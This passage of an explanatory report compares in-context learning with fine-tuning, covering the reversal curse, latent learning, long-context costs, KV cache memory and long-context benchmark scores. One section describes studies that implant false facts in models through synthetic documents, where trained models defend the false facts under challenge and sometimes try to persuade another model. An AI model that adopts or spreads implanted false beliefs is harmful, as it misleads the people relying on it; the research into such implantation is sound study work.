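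The procedure also adapts to the training problems. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of training data that vary much more in some directions than in others. A model can learn to rescale its steps accordingly, and will then learn new problems much faster than plain gradient descent would, as long as they resemble the training problems.

How well a model learns new tasks from its context depends heavily on the variety of tasks in its training. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a threshold in models of linear regression. A model that has seen too few different tasks falls back on the ones it memorised, but above the threshold it can work out new tasks from their examples. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) found a similar transition for tasks outside the range used in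 training, where enough variety moved transformers from a specialised solution to one that worked for every linear function in the test.

These results give some support to Amodei's expectation that broad training will teach models to learn unfamiliar things in context. But all of the tasks were linear functions that a model could infer from a short list of examples. An editor's tasks don't share a common form like this, and some of the feedback arrives months later. The experiments don't settle Patel's doubt about whether practice on short tasks prepares a model for such a job.

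### What disappears with the context

The temporary weights last only as long as the text that produces them stays in the context, and the model keeps no separate record of them. If compaction removes the example (2, 4), the slope in the worked example falls from 2 to 0.4, and the prediction at x = 3 falls from 6 to 1.2.

A note can restore a lesson in the next session, because the model computes new keys and values from it. If the note contains "the slope is 2", the model may not need the original examples. But the model loses anything that is in neither the note nor its weights.

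The learning procedure also stays the same from one session to the next. A person who has learned several house styles may get quicker at learning the next one. An assistant with frozen weights can get quicker only if its context contains something that helps, such as advice on how to learn a house style. Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose that a model save what it learns in context to a long-term memory and occasionally consolidate it into the weights. They think a permanently frozen model could not keep up with fundamental changes in its data or in what its users need.

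## Does a lesson in context work like the same lesson in the weights?

Training a model on examples has different effects from putting them in its context, even though a change to the weights can in principle mimic the effect of a context. Researchers have compared the two by giving a model the same information once in its context and once as fine-tuning data. Models usually use a fact more flexibly when they can read it in context, but hold it more firmly after training on it. Training tends to work better when there are a great many examples of a single task.

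### The reversal curse

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, on sentences about invented celebrities. Some facts were written with the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and others with the description first. Each fact came in 30 wordings, all with the name and description in the same order.

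The researchers then gave the model descriptions and asked for the names. When the description had also come first in training, the largest version of GPT-3 was right 96.7% of the time. When the name had come first, it was never right, and it assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one. A model that had learned "A is B" could not identify A from B, a failure the researchers named the reversal curse.

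The curse does not apply to text in the context. With three worked examples in its prompt, the same model correctly reversed every statement it was given there. Berglund and colleagues tried different model sizes, a larger data set, and extra facts that appeared in both orders, but none of these changes to the training helped. They suggest a training step that makes the film more likely after Daphne Barrington's name may change what the model associates with her, but does not train it to predict her name from the film.

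They found a similar gap in real-world knowledge. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This evidence is weaker, because OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to avoid revealing information about individuals. However, Meta's Llama models without such training were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

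Later researchers found ways to reduce the problem. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and got far better results on reversals. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models to fill in hidden parts of each sentence, which raised the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 on the celebrity questions from near zero to 45%.

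But accuracy fell back to zero if the training never hid the names that the models had to supply in the test. The models' internal representations of a fact and its reverse also remained far apart, with no simple mathematical relation between them. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models probably store the two directions as separate entries, which would mean that the remedy works by teaching the model a second fact. Their tests may, however, have missed a more complicated link.

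### The same facts by both routes

Reversal is only one kind of inference. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested several kinds with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They wrote most of their facts in nonsense words so that the model could not rely on what it already knew.

One data set contained 100 comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". The model then had to choose between "glon are less dangerous than femp" and the opposite. Another contained 69 syllogisms, in which two statements imply a third. From "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", the model had to infer that all troff are yomp. The richest data set described 110 categories of animals and objects in 2,200 short articles. Its structure came from the real world, but the names were made up, so dogs were "gruds" and mammals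 were "abmes".

In one condition, the researchers put the training documents in the model's context and asked questions about them. For the largest data sets, they included only an eighth of the documents, because the model got worse as the context grew and many documents repeated each other. In the other condition, they fine-tuned the model on the documents and asked the same questions without the documents in context.

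They also tried a combination. They had a model rephrase and reverse individual sentences, then gave it the whole training set and asked what followed from each document. They added its inferences to the fine-tuning data.

| Test | Plain fine-tuning | In context | Fine-tuning with added inferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversals about invented celebrities | Near zero | Near the maximum | About as good as in context |
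| Reversals in nonsense words | Weakest | Somewhat better | Better still |
| Syllogisms in nonsense words | Above chance | Much better | Better still |
| Reversals and syllogisms about the 110 categories | Above chance | Better | Often the best |
| Categories with only one stated fact | Poor | Barely better | Still difficult |

The added inferences all followed from the original documents, so they contained no new information. The weights can therefore support these conclusions, but plain fine-tuning often doesn't produce them. A person or a model has to work them out before training. For the editor's rule about numbers, that would mean writing out how the rule applies to tables, quotations and page references, and then training on the results.

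Learning in context did not always work better than fine-tuning. A smaller Gemini model did worse on the syllogisms about the 110 categories when it read the documents than when it trained on them. When Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with invented words, in-context accuracy fell considerably. Plain fine-tuning also got some reversals about the 110 categories right, probably because related facts pointed to the same answer. If the training data include the fact that eagles have wings, for example, the model can more easily guess that eagles are a type of bird.

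The study covered only Gemini 1.5 models and no reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so the size of the gap may well differ today. But the reversal curse has appeared in several families of models.

### Learning things before they are needed

While correcting manuscripts, an assistant might notice which authors deliver late. That doesn't help with numerals, but it would help if the editor later asked for a production schedule. Psychologists call this latent learning. In classic experiments, rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored a maze and ignored the food and water in it. When they later became hungry or thirsty, they hurried to the right place.

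In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) argue that models that learn only through their weights are bad at applying what they learned in one task to another. They trained transformers from scratch on 4,096 codebooks, each translating 40 symbols into code. Some training documents listed a codebook's translations, some used it to encode a message, and some did both. For some codebooks, they left a few symbols out of every encoding exercise but kept them in the lists.

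After training, the model could recite those lists. It could also encode messages with the missing symbols if the list was in its context. Without the list in context, it failed almost completely. It had learned the translations and how to encode, but it couldn't combine them.

The researchers then trained and tested a model that received a relevant earlier document mixed with a few irrelevant ones. This model encoded the missing symbols well. They repeated the experiment in mazes, where agents had trained to find 15 of 20 objects and often passed the other five. Records of earlier episodes helped the agents reach those five, but the agents still did much worse on them than on the objects they had trained to find.

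Retrieved text helps only if the model has learned how to use it. In a test of reversals, researchers removed the training documents that showed a fact and its reverse together. The model then answered only about 12% of new reversals correctly, even with the right document in its context.

This is a good argument for keeping records of experience even if developers learn to update weights safely. A developer who trains a model on an experience has to guess how the model will need to use it, and storing a record doesn't require that guess. But the researchers chose the relevant documents themselves. A working assistant would have to find the emails about late chapters on its own, and a request for a schedule may not resemble them.

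### Hundreds of examples

Some lessons are hard to state as facts. For example, a person who sorts customer requests learns from hundreds of cases. For lessons like this, fine-tuning works much better than putting the lesson in context.

Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, gave versions of Llama 2 up to about 2,000 examples at once. One task was to sort bank customers' questions into 77 categories, such as a lost or stolen card. Going from 10 examples to 1,000 raised the accuracy of a version with an 80,000-token window by an average of 37 percentage points across five such tasks.

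With small sets of examples, putting them in context generally worked better than LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains only a small addition to the model. With far more examples than the context window could hold, fine-tuning all the weights gave the best results on most tasks. But on the task with the most categories (151), neither kind of fine-tuning ever beat context with the same number of examples.

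*Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) reports that three examples in context worked as well as fine-tuning on 5,000. Beyond 900 examples, in-context performance dropped sharply, but fine-tuning kept improving with more data. Bertsch and colleagues saw no significant drop as they added examples, so the point where fine-tuning becomes the better choice must depend on the model and the task.

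Both studies used ordinary language, which gives a model many chances to recognise something familiar. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) removed most of that help by inventing grammars that generate strings of symbols. They showed the same strings to 18 open models, either in context or in training. A model passed if it rated correct strings as more likely than strings with one small error. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

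Every model scored above 0.99 when fine-tuned on enough strings, such as 512. With at most 32 strings in context, model families averaged between 0.59 and 0.78. These figures come from different amounts of data, but most models also scored higher with fine-tuning when the number of strings was equal. Three models with about 7 billion weights scored nearly as well in context as they did after fine-tuning.

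In-context learning worked worst when the strings used symbols that were rare in the models' pre-training data. This supports the idea that examples in a context work partly by drawing on what a model learned in pre-training. But the largest of these models had only 13 billion weights, and larger models within a family were often better at learning from context. A current model might handle an unusual house style much better.

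A model with specialised training can still beat a strong recent model. *OraclePhys* (2026) describes a model with 8 billion weights that trained on 4,000 problems in structural mechanics. It clearly outscored Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which had 32 worked examples in its context and did no better than a simple formula. A few dozen examples were not enough to match the specialised model, which had over a hundred times as many. A longer prompt might have closed some of the gap.

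*When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) gives a mathematical account of these results. If all the examples fit in the context window, they already contain everything the model could learn from training on them, so fine-tuning can do better only to the extent that the model fails to use the examples in its context. If they don't all fit, fine-tuning has a further advantage because it can also use the examples left out. A model that used its context better would therefore need fine-tuning less, as long as the examples fit in its window.

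### How firmly does a model believe what it reads?

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, gave Llama 3.3 70B false facts, such as that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. To tell the model a fact, they wrote 20 persuasive prompts and used the most effective one. To train it on a fact, they generated 40,000 documents that treated the fact as true, including news articles and textbook passages, and mixed them with the same number of ordinary web pages.

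Both methods affected more than the model's direct answers. The model used the wrong temperature in code for a smart oven, and the false fact also influenced its estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. On this measure, putting the false fact in context worked about as well as training the model on it.

The difference appeared when the researchers challenged the model. They told it to answer from common sense and first principles, asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the false fact, and had another model argue against it for four turns. The model often abandoned the false fact if it came from a prompt, but usually defended it if it came from training, and sometimes tried to persuade the other model. In a separate test with a different model, longer reasoning did little to weaken the trained beliefs.

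Training worked less well for obvious falsehoods. After training on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, the model used the law in physics problems but recognised it as an error when asked to criticise a text.

The researchers also looked for signs of belief inside the model using probes, simple classifiers that learn to separate true from false statements by the model's internal activity. Ordinary probes mostly classed the false facts as true, whether the model had read them in context or been trained on them. Stricter probes, trained on the implanted facts themselves, classed most of them as false. The only exceptions were the most plausible of the facts the model had been trained on.

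These tests probably exaggerate how fragile an ordinary note would be. Most of the false facts contradicted something in the model's earlier training, whereas a rule about numerals is a preference with no evidence against it. Resistance to challenge is also not always good. If the publishing house changes its style, or the editor made a mistake, the assistant should give up the old rule easily.

Developers can also train a model to treat facts in its context more like its own knowledge. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained a small model on documents about invented facts, each preceded by a prompt that stated the fact in a special tag. They then tested it with new facts in the tag. On simple questions, the rate at which the model treated these new facts as its own knowledge rose from 9% before training to 65% with 100 training facts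 and 86% with 10,000.

The starting figure is low partly because an answer counted as a failure if it named the prompt as its source, which the original model almost always did when it went along with a fact. Naming the source might be useful in an office assistant, because an editor can correct a mistaken note more easily if the assistant mentions it. When challenged repeatedly, the new model still gave way more often than models trained on one particular fact.

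Training on a single fact also had side effects, separate from the damage caused by many successive updates. Slocum and colleagues found that a model brought up the fact when answering unrelated questions unless they mixed ordinary web pages into the training and marked the invented documents. In Sutradhar and Roger's experiments, models trained on a single fact became worse at telling real things from invented ones, though their scores on general benchmarks hardly changed. The model that learned to believe its prompt kept most of this ability.

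### Does compression force abstraction?

Patel objects to keeping everything in context partly because people compress their experience. The argument for storing a lesson in the weights is that training has to fit many examples into a fixed number of weights. A general rule takes up less room than a list of cases, so training should favour the rule. A model with all the cases in its context can instead look up the most similar one.

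The best evidence on this question comes from *Connecting the Dots* (2024), which tested whether models could work out something hidden, such as a mathematical function, from clues scattered across many documents. On every task, fine-tuned models did better than models given examples in context. But the researchers used up to 32,000 relevant examples for fine-tuning in one task, made no special effort to improve the in-context results, and did not let the models reason step by step about the examples in their context.

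Bertsch and colleagues also found signs that models look up useful examples as needed, without first combining the whole set into a rule. Accuracy barely changed when each example in the context could draw only on nearby examples and only the final question could draw on all of them.

Other results count against the argument. If fine-tuning had produced a deeper understanding of the invented grammars, it should have helped more than context did with related grammars. Ghosh and colleagues tested this by changing one to five of the rules. Fine-tuning and context did about equally well, and both worked only for the grammar closest to the original. The reversal curse is an even clearer counterexample. "A is B" and "B is A" are the same fact, so the obvious compression would be to store them as one entry, yet models appear to store them separately.

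*Latent learning* suggests that training does compress the data, but in a way that stays too close to its task and format. Pre-training also trains models to use whatever is in their context flexibly, because that helps them predict text. With a small data set, a model with billions of weights has room to memorise a few hundred sentences, so it is under little pressure to find a rule. Compression may explain why pre-training on trillions of tokens produces general abilities, but that doesn't mean training on a week of one editor's corrections would produce them too.

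### Reminders, and combining what a model knows

The most practical advantage of training a lesson into the weights is that it no longer has to be in the context. The fine-tuned models in the grammar tests needed no examples in the prompt, and GPT-3 could name the invented celebrities without being shown the training sentences again.

But GPT-3 could do so only if the question followed the order of its training. The codebook model likewise needed a list in its context even though it could already recite it. Knowledge in the weights is always present, but using it depends on the right cue, which an unexpected question may not provide.

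Supporters of weight updates also expect new knowledge in the weights to combine with the model's other knowledge, and there is some evidence that it does. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model on statements that a fictional chatbot called Pangolin speaks German. When they prompted the model to act as Pangolin, it answered in German. In another experiment, models trained to choose risky options described themselves as risky. The model trained on the inverse cube law also changed its estimate of the chance of finding planets around other stars.

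However, a model can also combine a fact in context with knowledge in its weights. The prompted models in the same study drew indirect conclusions from false facts too, such as how a higher oven temperature would affect a bakery's costs. And models often fail to combine facts that they learned separately in training. Lampinen and colleagues cite work in which models learned that A leads to B and that B leads to C, but could not infer that A leads to C. They say that models sometimes succeed at such tasks, but usually at low rates.

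### Which route does better?

| Property | Lesson in context | Lesson in the weights | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible use | A capable model can reverse a fact and draw conclusions from it, but unfamiliar symbols cause trouble | Works best on questions like those in training, unless the training data spell out further inferences | Context for new facts; weights for one task with very many examples |
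| Durability | Lost with the session unless something saves it, and often gives way under challenge | Outlasts the session, and plausible facts usually survive challenge | Weights |
| Dependence on a cue | The text has to be in the window every time | Needs no text, but the question has to resemble the training | Weights for routine work; context for unexpected uses |
| Effect on unrelated behaviour | None once the text is gone | Can intrude on other topics or blur the line between real and invented things | Context |

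## How much experience fits in a context window, and at what cost?

Models use new facts most flexibly when those facts are in their context, so one way to build an assistant that learns on the job would be to keep everything it has seen there. The leading models' context windows can hold about ten days of an office worker's reading and thinking. Longer windows are technically possible, but every extra token takes up memory and increases the computation needed to process each later token.

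### A working life in tokens

Epoch AI bases its estimate on a person who reads 30,000 tokens a day, about three research papers, and thinks for six hours at the speed of speech. At 125 words a minute, that is 45,000 words of thought, or 60,000 tokens. Reading and thinking together come to close to 100,000 tokens a day, or about 35 million a year.

That year has 360 days. With 250 working days, the total would be nearer 25 million tokens, and a forty-year career would come to about a billion. Epoch AI thinks the real figures may be higher, because people can often think faster than they talk. About two thirds of the total is thought, which nobody can record from an employee. In a model's context, the model's own written reasoning would take up that space.

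Audio and images take far more tokens than text. Epoch AI assumes 250 tokens per screenshot and two screenshots a second, which uses a million tokens in about 33 minutes. The 250-token estimate is realistic, since Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* lists 258 tokens per image for one of Google's models. The same price list gives 25 tokens per second of audio, so an hour of recorded speech takes 90,000 tokens, nine times as many as a transcript at 125 words a minute.

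| What the context holds | Tokens per working day | Time to fill a million tokens | Six months (125 working days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text and thought | About 100,000 | 10 days | 12.5 million |
| Eight hours of audio | 720,000 | 11 hours | 90 million |
| Eight hours of screenshots | 14.4 million | 33 minutes | 1.8 billion |

Epoch AI's figure of 10 billion tokens for eight months of screenshots assumes recording day and night. At eight hours a day, 10 billion tokens would last almost 700 working days. Two screenshots a second is also wasteful when someone spends five minutes reading one page. But a video editor works with pictures and sound. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel estimates that an hour of video takes around a million tokens, so a three-hour interview would fill about three of today's context windows.

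### Windows and prices in December 2026

| Model | Context window, in tokens | New input, per million tokens | Input reread from the cache, per million | Output, per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Up to 1 million | $8 | $0.20 | $40 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,048,576 | $4 | $0.20 | $20 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, up to 272,000 input tokens | 1,050,000 | $8 | $0.40 | $40 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, longer requests | 1,050,000, of which 922,000 can be input | $16 | $0.80 | $60 |

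The Claude prices come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the Gemini prices from Google Cloud, and the size of Gemini's window from AI Toolbox (2026). The figures for OpenAI's model come from *GPT-6.2 Astra* in TrustList, a software directory. OpenAI's own page for the previous version, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists the same window and the same surcharge for long requests.

These windows are hardly larger than that of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the 2025 model Epoch AI used as its example when estimating that context lengths were growing 30-fold a year. The reason is probably cost. According to Epoch AI, Google DeepMind had a version of the older Gemini 1.5 Pro with a 10-million-token window but did not release it because it was too expensive to run.

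Reading a million tokens once costs $8 with Claude and $4 with Gemini. But the harness resends the whole context after every action, so an agent that took 500 steps in a day with a full window would incur $4,000 in input charges on Claude at the normal rate, or $100 at the cache rate.

If a provider sold a 35-million-token window at the same rates, Claude could read a year of work for $280, but each further request would cost $7. Five hundred requests would cost $3,500, far more than a publishing house pays an editor for a day.

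The price of cached input, which the model has already processed, has fallen faster than the price of new input. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI cut the price of new input by 20% and cached input by 60%. Anthropic had already cut the price of cache reads to a quarter of what it was for the previous version of its model, according to its *Claude Fable 5.1*.

### The memory bill

For every token in the context, a model stores a key and a value in each layer, for each of its key-value heads. The size of the KV cache is therefore

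bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

The 2 stands for the key and the value, and the head size is how many numbers each of them contains. Meta has published the design of Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head size of 128 and 2 bytes per number:

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or 320 KB

At this rate, a million tokens would need about 330 GB, more than twice the 140 GB that the model's weights take up. A single assistant's experience over a year, at 35 million tokens, would need about 11.5 TB, which is most of the fast memory in a 72-GPU Nvidia GB200 NVL72 rack.

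Llama 3 70B's 64 query heads share 8 sets of keys and values. If each head had its own set, the cache would be eight times as large. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish these numbers for their leading models, which may well need less memory per token.

To offer a window of 10 million or 100 million tokens, a provider has to store the whole KV cache on its GPUs and move it around, which is the engineering problem Amodei had in mind when Patel asked him about windows of that size. Developers also have to train models at those lengths, which takes time. Epoch AI points out that researchers will try fewer new methods if a model has to work for weeks before they can judge each one.

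### Patel's 35-million-fold difference

Patel uses the same 320 KB per token to compare storage in context with storage in weights. Llama 3 70B has 70 billion weights of 16 bits each, and Meta trained it on 15 trillion tokens, which works out to about 0.075 bits of weights per training token. The KV cache takes 320 KB, or 2.6 million bits, for each token in context, about 35 million times as much.

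The ratio explains why a model can quote exactly from its context but only rarely from its training data. It also supports Patel's view that a cache cannot keep growing as a model learns from more users.

However, it compares storage space and is a poor measure of how much the model has learned. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to record which one appeared. The rest of the 2.6 million bits holds intermediate results that the model can recompute from the text and its weights. A year of 35 million tokens takes up perhaps 140 MB as plain text. Keeping the intermediate results for that year available for attention takes far more memory.

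The 0.075-bit figure is also an average. Training text is very repetitive, and a model may devote much more capacity to a rare fact than to the thousandth copy of a familiar sentence.

### How computation grows with length

Attention compares each new token with all the earlier ones. The thousandth token needs about a thousand comparisons and the millionth needs about a million, so a text ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many comparisons in total.

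For short texts this hardly matters, because most of the computation goes into applying the weights. In Llama 3 70B that takes about 140 billion operations per token, however long the context is. Attention adds about 2.6 million operations for every token already there. (Each of the 64 query heads in each of the 80 layers needs four operations for each of its 128 numbers: a multiplication and an addition to compare the keys, and the same again to combine the values.)

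Attention and the weights take equal amounts of computation when the context holds about 53,000 tokens. At a million tokens, attention takes 19 times as much as the weights, and at 35 million it takes about 650 times as much. The hardware also has to read the cache from memory for every token the model writes, and at a million tokens the cache is 330 GB.

### Making a long context cheaper

Sparse attention lets each token attend to only some of the earlier ones. A simple version uses only the last few thousand tokens. Other versions run a quick, rough comparison over the whole text and then apply full attention to the best matches, say 2,000 of them. The full attention step then takes no more computation at a million tokens than at 2,000, although the rough comparison still takes longer as the text grows. The model usually still has to store every key and value, because any of them might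 be selected for a later token. If the rough comparison misses the editor's remark about numerals, the assistant may write "7 chapters" even though the rule is in its context.

Layers with a fixed-size state also save memory. Like attention without the softmax, they keep a single matrix instead of separate keys and values for each token. For keys and values of 128 numbers each, the matrix has 128 × 128 = 16,384 entries. An ordinary cache reaches that size after 64 tokens, while the matrix stays that size even after 35 million. But the matrix loses detail as it takes in more tokens, even in newer designs that train the state a little as they process text. Developers therefore often combine these layers with ordinary attention. If Llama 3 70B used ordinary attention in only a quarter of its layers, the cache for a year would shrink from 11.5 TB to about 2.9 TB.

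Providers can also reuse a cached prefix, the part of a request that is identical to the start of an earlier one. A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so if every request begins with the same 300-page style manual, the provider can compute the manual's cache once and load it for later requests. This is why cached input costs 20 to 40 times less than new input. If someone changes a rule on page 2, though, the model has to process everything after the change again. Storing the cache also takes up space, and for GPT-6.2 Astra, TrustList gives a price of $10 per million tokens for 30 minutes and $20 for 12 hours. After a weekend, the cache would have expired and the model would have to process the manual again at the full price.

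Compression makes the cache smaller. Storing each number in one byte instead of two halves its size, with some loss of precision. Cache compaction replaces the keys and values of a long text with a much smaller set that gives nearly the same results when the model attends to it. Developers can also train the smaller set. In *Cartridges* (2025), Eyuboglu and colleagues have a model generate conversations about some documents. They then keep the model's weights frozen and train a small cache on those conversations until the model responds with it much as it would with the documents in its context.

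In Llama 3 70B, a trained cache the size of 2,000 tokens would take up about 655 MB, whether it represented one manual or a hundred. Training the cache is an upfront cost, and an editor could not open it to correct a rule. Epoch AI suggests that a trained cache might hold tacit knowledge, which people find hard to put into words, much better than a text summary could.

Patel mentions sparse attention and cache compaction among several ideas that already work, so he doubts that model design is the main obstacle to continual learning. He thinks the harder problem may be deciding how a session should change the weights.

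### What compaction loses

The remedy most users encounter is compaction into a text summary. It is common enough that *GPT-6.2*, in OpenAI's developer documentation, lists it among the core concepts. If a model summarises a million tokens in 5,000, a cache like Llama's shrinks from 330 GB to 1.6 GB, and rereading the summary costs a tenth of a cent at Claude's cache rate.

A summary can be accurate and still fail, as it did when Claude Code kept undoing the optimisation described by Patel (2025). The optimised code was still in the files after compaction, but the reason for it was lost, and without that reason the code may well have looked needlessly complicated. A model has to write its summary before it knows what the rest of the work will require, and the reason for a finished piece of code seems unimportant until someone proposes to change it.

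Patel's account is one user's experience from the middle of 2025, and he did not count how often this happened. Summaries may have improved since then. Still, the losses can add up over a long job, because each new summary draws on the previous one. At the time, Claude Code compacted its session about every 30 minutes, or 16 times in an eight-hour day. If each summary kept 90% of the details that would matter later, fewer than one in five of those from the first half hour would be left by the end of the day.

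A harness can reduce the damage by saving the full transcript in a file, where the model can look up what the summary omitted. This works only if there is some sign that something is missing, and in Patel's case the code would have given no such sign.

Epoch AI accepts that text summaries lose information about how people do their work, but expects larger context windows to make the problem less serious. Six months of text and thought, about 12.5 million tokens, would have to shrink 2,500-fold to fit into a 5,000-token summary, but only 25-fold to fit into 500,000 tokens. Epoch AI also proposes "sleep-time compute", in which an idle model connects new information with what it already has and rewrites its stored context to be more useful. Employers would first have to record the work in a form that a model can read, including conversations that currently go unrecorded.

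## How well do models use a long context?

The leading models can find a single distinctive sentence in a very long text almost every time. They are less reliable when similar sentences surround it or when answering a question depends on several passages, and they usually get worse as the text gets longer. There is much less research on whether models can learn a new skill from a long document.

### Finding, combining and applying

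| Ability | How researchers test it | Sample item |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a passage | Plant one sentence in a long text and ask about it | Somewhere in a pile of essays, the writer mentions a classmate's tip to write every week. What was the best writing advice from the classmate? |
| Combining scattered facts | Ask a question that depends on several distant passages | In a long chat history, a user mentions a gardening workshop and, elsewhere, planting tomato saplings. How many days passed between the two? |
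| Applying a rule or skill | Supply a text that teaches something new, then set fresh problems | Here is a grammar book for Kalamang. Translate this sentence into Kalamang. |

Success at the first task does not prove success at the other two, though people often treat it as proof. An assistant that can find the editor's remark about numerals may still be unable to work out from dozens of emails which authors deliver late. Editing a new manuscript in the house style requires the ability in the last row, which matters most for learning a job.

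### From "Lost in the Middle" to NoLiMa

In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues showed in *Lost in the Middle* that models had more trouble with information near the middle of their context than at the beginning or end. Newer models have since scored almost perfectly on the standard needle-in-a-haystack test, which asks a model to find a sentence planted in a long text. But the question usually repeats words from the planted sentence, so the model can find it by matching words.

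*NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can find a sentence in a text when the question doesn't share its key words. In one example, the sentence said that a character called Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question was which character had been to Dresden. To answer, a model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. The paper tested 13 models with advertised context windows of at least 128,000 tokens. At 32,000 tokens, 11 of them scored less than half of what they had scored on short texts. OpenAI's GPT-4o, one of the best, fell from 99.3% to 69.7%.

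Putting matching words back in made the task much easier. Accuracy fell with length even when the planted sentence was among the last 2,000 tokens, so position mattered less than *Lost in the Middle* would suggest. One complaint about the test is that 72.4% of its questions need outside knowledge, so it measures that knowledge as well as the use of context. But a lack of knowledge can't explain GPT-4o's decline, because it could answer nearly all the questions in short texts.

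### Chroma's "Context Rot"

The complaint that long contexts are unreliable comes from Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), which tested 18 models, including the leading ones of the time. Chroma sells a retrieval database, so it benefits if people believe this, but it published its code so others can repeat the experiments.

Chroma kept the question and the planted sentence the same and changed only the amount of text around them. Models did worse as the text grew, and they declined faster when the question was less similar to the planted sentence. Chroma also added distractors, which are sentences on the same topic that don't answer the question, such as a tip from a college professor when the question asks for one from a classmate. One distractor lowered accuracy and four lowered it further, and distractors lowered accuracy more as the text grew. Accuracy did not differ notably across the 11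 positions Chroma tried for the planted sentence.

The gardening question in the table is from another of Chroma's tests, which has 306 questions about past conversations. Each model saw either the full history, about 113,000 tokens on average, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. All the models did much better with the short version. With the full history, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the dates of the workshop and the planting were not in the chat, although they were. Letting models reason before answering helped with both versions, but they still did better with the short one.

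Part of the drop came from models saying that they could not find an answer. Claude models tended to do this, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer. The test counts both as errors, but an editor would much rather have an assistant that admits it isn't sure.

### Does length alone do harm?

In Chroma's tests, a model might have failed because it never found the relevant passage. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to rule out this explanation in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They inserted up to 30,000 tokens of essays between the information and the question in short arithmetic, general knowledge and programming problems. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the problem word for word.

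With 30,000 tokens in its context, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B could recite 970 of 1,000 general knowledge problems perfectly, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2 percentage points. On a simpler task, adding three numbers from a list of 50, its score fell from 96% to about 37% with only about 7,000 tokens of essays in its context.

Du and colleagues then made the extra text less and less distracting:

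- They replaced the essays with blank spaces. Llama still lost 48 points on the addition task at 30,000 tokens.
- They put the blank spaces before the information, so that the information and the question were next to each other. Llama lost up to 20 points, and Mistral 7B, the other small model they tested, lost up to 17.
- They put the filler back in the middle and blocked the model's attention to it completely. The model then saw the same words as in the short problem, only further apart. Llama lost 50 points on the addition task, and Mistral lost 34.

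The larger commercial models held up much better. With 30,000 blank spaces, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school arithmetic, 1 on general knowledge and none on the addition task. Google's Gemini 2.0 improved at arithmetic. The figures for Claude are probably wrong, since two of its four rows of results are identical. The study is therefore strong evidence that length alone can hurt a small model, but weaker evidence about large ones.

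A simple remedy in the same study was to have the model copy out the relevant information and then solve the problem in a fresh context containing only the copy. With about 26,000 tokens of essays in the original context, this raised Mistral's arithmetic score from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained at most 4 points on a different test. The remedy works only if the model can tell which information it will need.

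### Scores at a million tokens

The leading models have context windows of about the same size, but in early 2026 they differed greatly in how well they used them. The scores below are from the first half of the year, so the models tested are at least one version behind the current ones.

| Test | Model | Around 256,000 tokens | Around 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRCR v2, with eight similar requests | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 76% |
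| MRCR v2, with eight similar requests | GPT-5.4 | – | 36.6% (512,000 to 1 million) |
| MRCR v2, with eight similar requests | Gemini 3 Pro | – | 24.5% |
| Graphwalks, following links | Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1 | 79.4 |
| Graphwalks, following links | Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9 | 68.1 |
| Graphwalks, finding direct links | Claude Mythos 5 | – | 97.5 |
| Graphwalks, finding direct links | Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 83.3 |

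MRCR tests whether a model can find the right item among several similar ones. A long conversation contains nearly identical requests, for example for poems about the same animal, and the model has to reproduce the reply to a particular one. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), a survey on a personal website, reports the scores and describes how a short context window can hide a weakness. GPT-5.2 scored 98.2% on texts of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, but its window ended at 256,000 tokens. The steep decline showed up only with GPT-5.4, which had a window of a million tokens.

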